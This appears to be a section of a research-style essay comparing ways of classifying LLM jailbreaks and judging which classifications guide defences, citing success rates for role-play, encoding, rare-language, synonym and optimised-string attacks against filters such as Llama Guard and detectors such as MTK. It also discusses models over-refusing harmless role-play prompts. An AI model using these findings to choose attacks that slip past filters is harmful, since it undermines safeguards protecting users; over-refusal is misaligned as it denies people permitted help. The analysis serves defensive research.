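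A broader test would compare the schemes directly. Before a company releases a model, researchers could give several groups of forecasters the same set of new attacks. One group would also see failure-mode labels, another would see lists of components, and a third would see only the prompts. Each forecaster would state a probability $p_i$ that attack $i$ succeeds on a given request. Once the model was out, the researchers would record the actual success rates $s_i$ and compute each forecaster's average error,

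$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-s_i)^2.$$

The 2023 results by class suggest that failure-mode labels would do little to help forecasters predict how well a new attack will work. The July 2026 tests suggest that component lists would help more, at least for models with weaker defences and forecasters who knew each component's record. If forecasters given the labels or the lists did no better than those who saw only the prompts, neither scheme would be much use for this kind of prediction.

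## Which scheme guides defences

Each kind of label suggests a different change to the model or to the filters around it. Defenders can also ignore the prompt and check the model's output.

| What the label identifies | What a defender might do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A visible pattern, such as role-play | Train the model or a filter to recognise it | Other patterns still work, and harmless prompts share this one |
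| An operation, such as encoding | Undo it, then check the plain text | The defender has to know how to undo it |
| Mismatched generalization | Add the uncovered kinds of input to safety training | Nobody can list them all |
| Competing objectives | Change how training weighs safety against other goals | A stronger preference for refusing may affect harmless requests too |
| Nothing about the prompt | Check the response | The checker has to understand the response |

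Few experiments have tested whether choosing a defence by the jailbreak prompt's label makes the defence work better. Most of the evidence comes from studies with other aims, starting with the 2023 tests of Claude and GPT-4.

### Training against one pattern

In tests by Wei and colleagues, role-play prompts almost always failed on Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role-play. On the larger set of 317 requests, the strongest of these prompts succeeded 86% of the time with GPT-4 and never with Claude.

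Developers can train a model to resist a visible pattern, but Claude also refused a harmless question placed in the role-play prompts. Wei and colleagues tested only one such question, so their results can't show how much the training impaired ordinary role-play.

The protection was also narrow. Claude answered 12 of the 32 requests when they were in code, 15 when they came with distracting tasks, and 19 when the prompt disguised words that GPT-4 had picked out as sensitive. For every request, at least one of the 28 attacks worked. For 99% of the requests in the larger set, at least one of three attacks worked, even though one of the three was the role-play prompt that always failed.

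Wei and colleagues attribute role-play attacks to competing objectives. Claude resisted role-play attacks, but other attacks of the same class, such as prompts that forbade refusals or long words, still sometimes worked. Claude had apparently learned to refuse a genre of prompt rather than to put safety ahead of its other goals in general, so the conflict between its goals remained.

### Safety-capability parity

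Wei and colleagues conclude that defenders need "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect. A company might, for example, use a small, cheap model to screen prompts for a large one. If only the large model can read a certain code, an attacker can write the request in that code and ask for the answer in it too, and the small model will recognise neither. Human reviewers may also struggle to read the encoded text.

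The researchers expect this gap to grow, because new abilities are hard to anticipate and more capable models may hide meaning in their responses in subtler ways. Models can also help attackers, as GPT-4 did by picking out the words to disguise.

*JailbreakRadar* tested its attacks against eight added defences, and its results fit the argument about filters. Encoded requests succeeded 16% of the time on average across nine models. Two filters from Meta, Prompt-Guard and the original Llama Guard, left that rate unchanged, while the later Llama Guard 3 cut it to 3%. Perhaps only Llama Guard 3 could read the encoding, though the filters also differ in other ways.

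A filter needs only the model abilities that an attack relies on, and some of these are simple to implement. For example, a short program can decode a standard encoding without a language model.

Equal ability isn't enough either, since GPT-4 could read the encoded requests and still answered 11 of 32. Parity can't guide defenders if every failure, including this one, is taken as evidence that the safety training was less sophisticated than the rest of the model. They would have to measure a filter's abilities separately, for instance by asking it harmless questions in the same code. Parity also does little about competing objectives, because a model can recognise a request as harmful and answer it anyway.

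### Acting on a failure mode

Adding the missing kinds of input to safety training one by one can't fix mismatched generalization, because there are too many of them. Ten codes, ten languages and ten output formats make 1,000 combinations, and training on all of them would still leave out any other code. Wider training can work only if the model learns to refuse harmful requests in combinations it hasn't seen. Wei and colleagues warn that more data and larger models won't guarantee this.

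Decoding a prompt before checking it can stop some of the same attacks with less effort. If software can turn ten codes back into plain English, the filter that follows only has to handle English. To set this up, a defender needs to know what attackers do to the text, but not whether the safety training covered it. However, the software won't help with codes it doesn't recognise, and in 2023 both GPT-4 and Claude could already devise their own ways to disguise text.

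Wei and colleagues suggest that developers may have to address competing objectives by building human values into the model from pretraining onwards instead of adding them afterwards, though they didn't test this idea.

The best evidence that a theory of failure can lead to a working defence comes from the retraining experiment by Qi and colleagues. Teaching a model to recover from a harmful start also made optimised strings much less successful, although the extra training used interrupted answers and none of these strings. A defence based on a cause therefore also worked against prompts that looked quite different. However, that cause was shallow safety training, which isn't one of the two original failure modes.

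### Giving a detector the taxonomy

Defenders can also put a taxonomy into a filter's instructions. *Guarding the Guardrails* tests this with GPT-5 on 91 dialogues from its red-teaming challenge. GPT-5 read the user's messages and had to name a jailbreak technique or answer "benign", once with the paper's taxonomy in its instructions and once without.

| | Detected with the taxonomy | Missed with the taxonomy |
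|---|---|---|
| Detected without it | 58 | 2 |
| Missed without it | 13 | 18 |

The detection rate rose from 65.9% to 78.0%. The result changed for 15 dialogues, improving in 13 and worsening in 2. If the taxonomy made no difference, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be about 0.007. This assumes the dialogues are independent. The evidence is probably somewhat weaker, because only 48 students took part in the challenge and the paper counts separate branches of a conversation as separate dialogues.

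The main problem is that all 91 dialogues were successful jailbreaks, so a detector that labelled everything a jailbreak would have scored 100%. Giving GPT-5 a long list of attack techniques may have made it better at spotting attacks, or just more likely to flag any dialogue. Only a test that included harmless dialogues could show which.

The paper treats wrongly blocking a prompt as the less severe error. This is doubtful for a public chatbot, where nearly all prompts are harmless.

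The experiment also can't show which kind of taxonomy helps, because it didn't compare this one with a rival taxonomy or with unrelated text of the same length. The researchers had refined their classes using the same challenge, so the classes may fit these dialogues unusually well. Because the seven families mix visible patterns with supposed causes, the gain could have come from either. The gain was 29.4 percentage points for attempts to make the model state falsehoods, but close to zero for attempts to cause non-physical harm.

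In a harder task, GPT-5 had to identify the techniques likely to make the target model comply. With the taxonomy, it found an average of 20% of the human labels at the second level of detail, up from 14% without it, and 23% at the third, up from 17%. Part of this improvement may come from using the same terms as the human labels. Without the taxonomy, GPT-5 described techniques in its own words, which the researchers then had to match to their categories.

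### Attacks a defence hasn't seen

A held-out family is a class of attacks that researchers keep out of a defence's training data so they can test the defence on it. Some detectors do very badly on these tests. For example, a detector that Piet and colleagues trained on human-written prompts caught only 10% to 14% of the successful prompts from two machine-generated families.

The comparison in *JailbreakRadar* shows which attacks a given defence can stop, but it isn't strictly a held-out test, because the paper doesn't establish which attacks the filters' developers had already used in training. The table gives average success rates for some of the attacks. The perplexity filter blocks text to which a language model assigns very low probability.

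| Attack | No added defence | Prompt-Guard | Perplexity filter | Llama Guard 3 | All eight defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular role-play prompts (average of three) | 49% | 0% | 49% | 18% | 0% |
| Encoded request | 16% | 16% | 16% | 3% | 2% |
| Translation into a rare language | 30% | 29% | 4% | 24% | 4% |
| Harmless-looking synonyms | 63% | 57% | 63% | 41% | 36% |
| Optimised string | 57% | 12% | 9% | 17% | 2% |
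| Repeated rewriting by another model | 65% | 59% | 65% | 38% | 19% |

Prompt-Guard stopped the role-play prompts completely. It was almost as effective against four automated attacks that start from human-written jailbreak prompts, including the strongest attack in the study, whose success rate fell from 87% to 0%. The researchers attribute this to the fixed set of starting texts, which makes the prompts resemble one another and differ from ordinary prompts. This result favours sorting by pattern, though the pattern here is closer to shared wording than to a broad class such as pretending. Prompt-Guard barely affected the two attacks in the table that produce varied, natural-looking text.

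The perplexity filter worked against rare languages and optimised strings but not against encoded requests. No pattern type groups rare languages with optimised strings while excluding encoded requests, and the mechanism of mismatched generalization, as Wang and colleagues apply it, covers all three. The filter depends on how improbable the text looks, which neither scheme records.

Combining defences helped less than one might expect. Suppose that defence $i$ alone lets a share $s_i$ of an attack's successes through, and that the defences fail independently. Then the success rate with all eight would be

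$$\text{rate with no defence}\times s_1\times s_2\times\dots\times s_8.$$

This gives about 9% for repeated rewriting and 26% for synonyms, but the measured rates were 19% and 36%. These figures are rough because they use averages over nine models, but they suggest that the defences tend to miss the same prompts. If so, adding filters that all look for familiar attacks would bring diminishing returns.

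*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* describes a detector, MTK, that needs no examples of jailbreaks. It compares the activations for a new prompt with those for 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts. At each layer of the protected model, it ranks the 1,600 by closeness to the new prompt and notes where the harmless ones first appear. If the five closest are harmful and the sixth is harmless, the rank is 6. (In practice, it averages the ranks of the ten nearest harmless prompts.)

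A prompt's ranks from all the layers form a profile, and an algorithm that has learned the usual profiles of harmless prompts flags any prompt whose profile is unusual. Harmless prompts should stay close to other harmless prompts in every layer. Jailbreak prompts tend to look harmful in the middle layers and move towards the harmless prompts in the deeper ones.

MTK was tested on ten attacks that were new to it, and its average AUROC was 0.940 across four older open models. AUROC is the probability that a detector rates a random jailbreak prompt as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. Compared with seven other detectors, MTK had the best score in 31 of the 40 pairings of attack and model.

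The paper also tests attacks that an algorithm optimised to evade each detector. Against four of the other detectors, these attacks both succeeded and escaped detection 60% of the time on a Llama 2 model and 88% on Vicuna. Against MTK, the figures were 17% and 13%. But an attacker can't optimise directly against a list of ranks, so the attack on MTK used an approximation, and a better approximation might make the attack more effective.

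The test prompts were also less independent of MTK's reference prompts than the paper suggests. It states that the two sets come from different datasets, but its own lists overlap. The researchers built the test attacks from requests in AdvBench, a public collection that also supplied some of the harmful reference prompts.

### Held out by pattern or by cause

None of these tests held out attacks by failure mode. Piet and colleagues separated human-written prompts from machine-generated ones, Kirch and colleagues left out one named method at a time, and MTK used no jailbreaks in training. The tests show whether a defence can cope with a new attack, but not whether knowing why one attack works helps to stop another that works for the same reason.

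The MTK paper allows a rough check. It credits three of the seven other detectors with covering both failure modes, competing objectives and mismatched generalization, and four with covering only competing objectives. If these labels are right, those four detectors should do badly on translation into a rare language, a standard example of mismatched generalization. But in the published scores, averaged over the four models, three of those four detectors did better on the translated requests than on the ten attacks overall, while two of the three credited with both failure modes did worse.

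This evidence covers only one attack on small, old models. If the harmless test prompts were mostly in English, a detector could have scored well just by reacting to an unfamiliar language. Still, anyone who chose a detector for this attack by its failure-mode label would probably have chosen a poor one.

To test the two schemes properly, researchers could train a detector on competing-objectives attacks and try it on mismatched-generalization attacks, then do the reverse. They would repeat this with attacks divided by visible pattern and then at random. The most useful scheme for defenders is the one whose divisions cause the largest drop in detection, because attacks in the same category respond to the same defence.

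### The MLCommons benchmark

A recent benchmark that Maple and colleagues ran for MLCommons indicates which attacks still work on open models. Across its 264 harmful requests and eight models, 11.08% of responses to plain requests were unsafe, compared with 18.65% under the eleven attacks that the researchers analysed. They call this difference of 7.57 percentage points the resilience gap.

Role-play and template attacks produced unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, and wrappers and schemas, which put the request in a structured format, did so 32.8% of the time. Rates for encoding, direct orders to disregard rules, and both categories of small changes to the text ranged from 12.0% to 14.9%. The researchers suggest that giving the model a legitimate-looking frame or a format to fill in works better than altering the surface of the request.

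Defenders can use these figures to decide where to look first, but not what to change. Encoding, for instance, may have done poorly because the models had learned to refuse encoded requests, or because some of them couldn't read the requests. In the second case, a more capable model would lose this protection unless the developer also extended its safety training. Finding out which explanation is right would require testing the models with harmless encoded questions.

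The results by type of harm suggest that strong refusals of plain requests don't carry over to disguised ones. The rates of unsafe responses to plain requests differed widely between types of harm, but under attack the rates for all eleven were between 14.78% and 22.66%. The rate for indiscriminate weapons, the second lowest for plain requests, rose from 3.65% to 17.85%.

The gap also differed greatly between models. The three with the fewest parameters had a mean gap of about 21 points. By a rough calculation from the published averages, the mean gap for the other five was close to zero. Maple and colleagues treat this difference as preliminary because they tested so few models. The gap for one of the three small models, Qwen 2.5 7B, may also be too large, because they used it to help choose the attack settings and one attack used nearly the same model to write its prompts.

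Readers cannot use the automated judge's measured error rates to correct the published results, because those rates do not match its behaviour on the full benchmark. Compared with human labels, the judge missed 16.4% of unsafe responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. At those rates, it would have flagged at least 37.9% of responses across the benchmark, however many were unsafe, but it flagged only 18.65% under attack. Perhaps the responses with human labels included fewer plain refusals, which are easy to judge.

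### Safer under attack

Three of the larger models (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than when asked plainly. Maple and colleagues suggest that the models may not have understood the altered requests, that the judge may not have understood disguised answers, or that the models may have recognised the form of a jailbreak and refused because of it. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

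In the last case, the models might also refuse harmless requests in the same form (over-refusal). All 264 requests were harmful, so the benchmark can't detect this. Maple and colleagues recommend reading resilience scores alongside scores for general ability, because a system that does nothing is trivially safe. A more direct check would be to apply the same attacks to harmless requests and count the refusals.

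*JailbreakRadar* provides stronger evidence that a model can react to the form of a prompt. Llama 3.1 answered all of the plain questions in two of the study's sixteen categories, adult content and undisclosed use of AI, and 90% of those about political activities. When the same questions were placed inside any of three popular role-play prompts, it answered none of them. The researchers conclude that the model's safeguards target the jailbreak text as well as the question.

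Some of those questions were probably harmless, since they appear to be the ones that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined and found questionable. If so, Llama 3.1 was refusing harmless questions because of their wrapping, much as Claude had in 2023.

The odds formula from the simplified account of training shows how this can happen. Suppose a model answers a harmful role-play prompt half the time, so the odds of answering are 1. The developer strengthens the preference for refusing role-play until those odds fall to $1/99$, a 1% chance. If the same change applies to a harmless role-play prompt that the model used to answer 95% of the time, the odds fall from 19 to $19/99$, a 16% chance. The developer can avoid this only if the training teaches the model to tell the two prompts apart.

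In one test on a Llama 2 model, the MTK filter caught 95% of jailbreak prompts while flagging 5% of ordinary harmless ones. If one prompt in 1,000 were a jailbreak, MTK would correctly flag 95 out of 100,000 prompts and wrongly flag 4,995, so about 98% of its alarms would be false. Refusing every flagged prompt would be a poor policy, but sending flagged prompts to a slower, more accurate check might be reasonable.

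A further test uses harmless prompts that sound alarming, such as a shopkeeper's question about how people shoplift. MTK flagged 2% of these. SelfDefend, a detector that uses another language model as a judge, caught 99% of the jailbreak prompts but also flagged 55% of these harmless ones. Giving it similar prompts as harmless training examples cut this to 26%. MTK already had such examples, since 200 of its 800 harmless reference prompts came from the same collection as the test prompts.

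Defences based on a pattern label are especially likely to cause over-refusal when the pattern is common in harmless writing. Few ordinary users send optimised gibberish, so blocking it rarely affects them, but many ask for stories and characters. Failure-mode labels can lead to the same problem. A developer who responds to mismatched generalization by adding only harmful encoded requests to the training data may end up with a model that refuses all encoded requests.

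### Checking the response

A defender could argue that this classification is unnecessary. A jailbreak does harm through the response, so an output filter can block a harmful response however the attacker got it. The filter doesn't need to detect role-play or use information about what the safety training covered, and a new kind of prompt may well lead to a familiar kind of harmful answer.

Studies of activations give this position some support. Chua and colleagues found that the internal signal for harm became strong again while a model answered a disguised request, and *Any-Depth Alignment* reports that a model's internal state can reveal harm deep into a response. Checks on responses may also partly explain why Timm and colleagues found no reliable attack on the strongest commercial models in July 2026, although outsiders can't separate the effect of filters from that of safety training.

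The MLCommons judge shows how hard it is to check responses well. It first looks for a refusal, then detects and decodes any unusual format, scores whether the response treats the harm as acceptable and whether it gives usable help, and finally applies a rule for the type of harm. It still made the errors described above, although it struck the best balance among the versions the team tried. Its designers had accepted more false alarms to miss fewer unsafe responses.

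The benchmark's judge can check a reply to a disguised prompt against the original plain request, but a filter on a live chatbot would have only the disguised version. This would make the filter's task harder, because a reply that looks like a harmless list may be harmful only as the answer to a question the filter can't decode.

The form of the attack also affects how well a checker works. Attacks can ask for the answer in a code, a story or a data format, and Maple and colleagues found that both software and people had more difficulty assessing such responses. They had to drop one attack, which relied on deceptive framing, from their analysis because of a limitation in the judge. A developer who relies on checking responses can do without a theory of why prompts work, but still needs a good list of the forms a harmful answer can take, to test the checker on each one.
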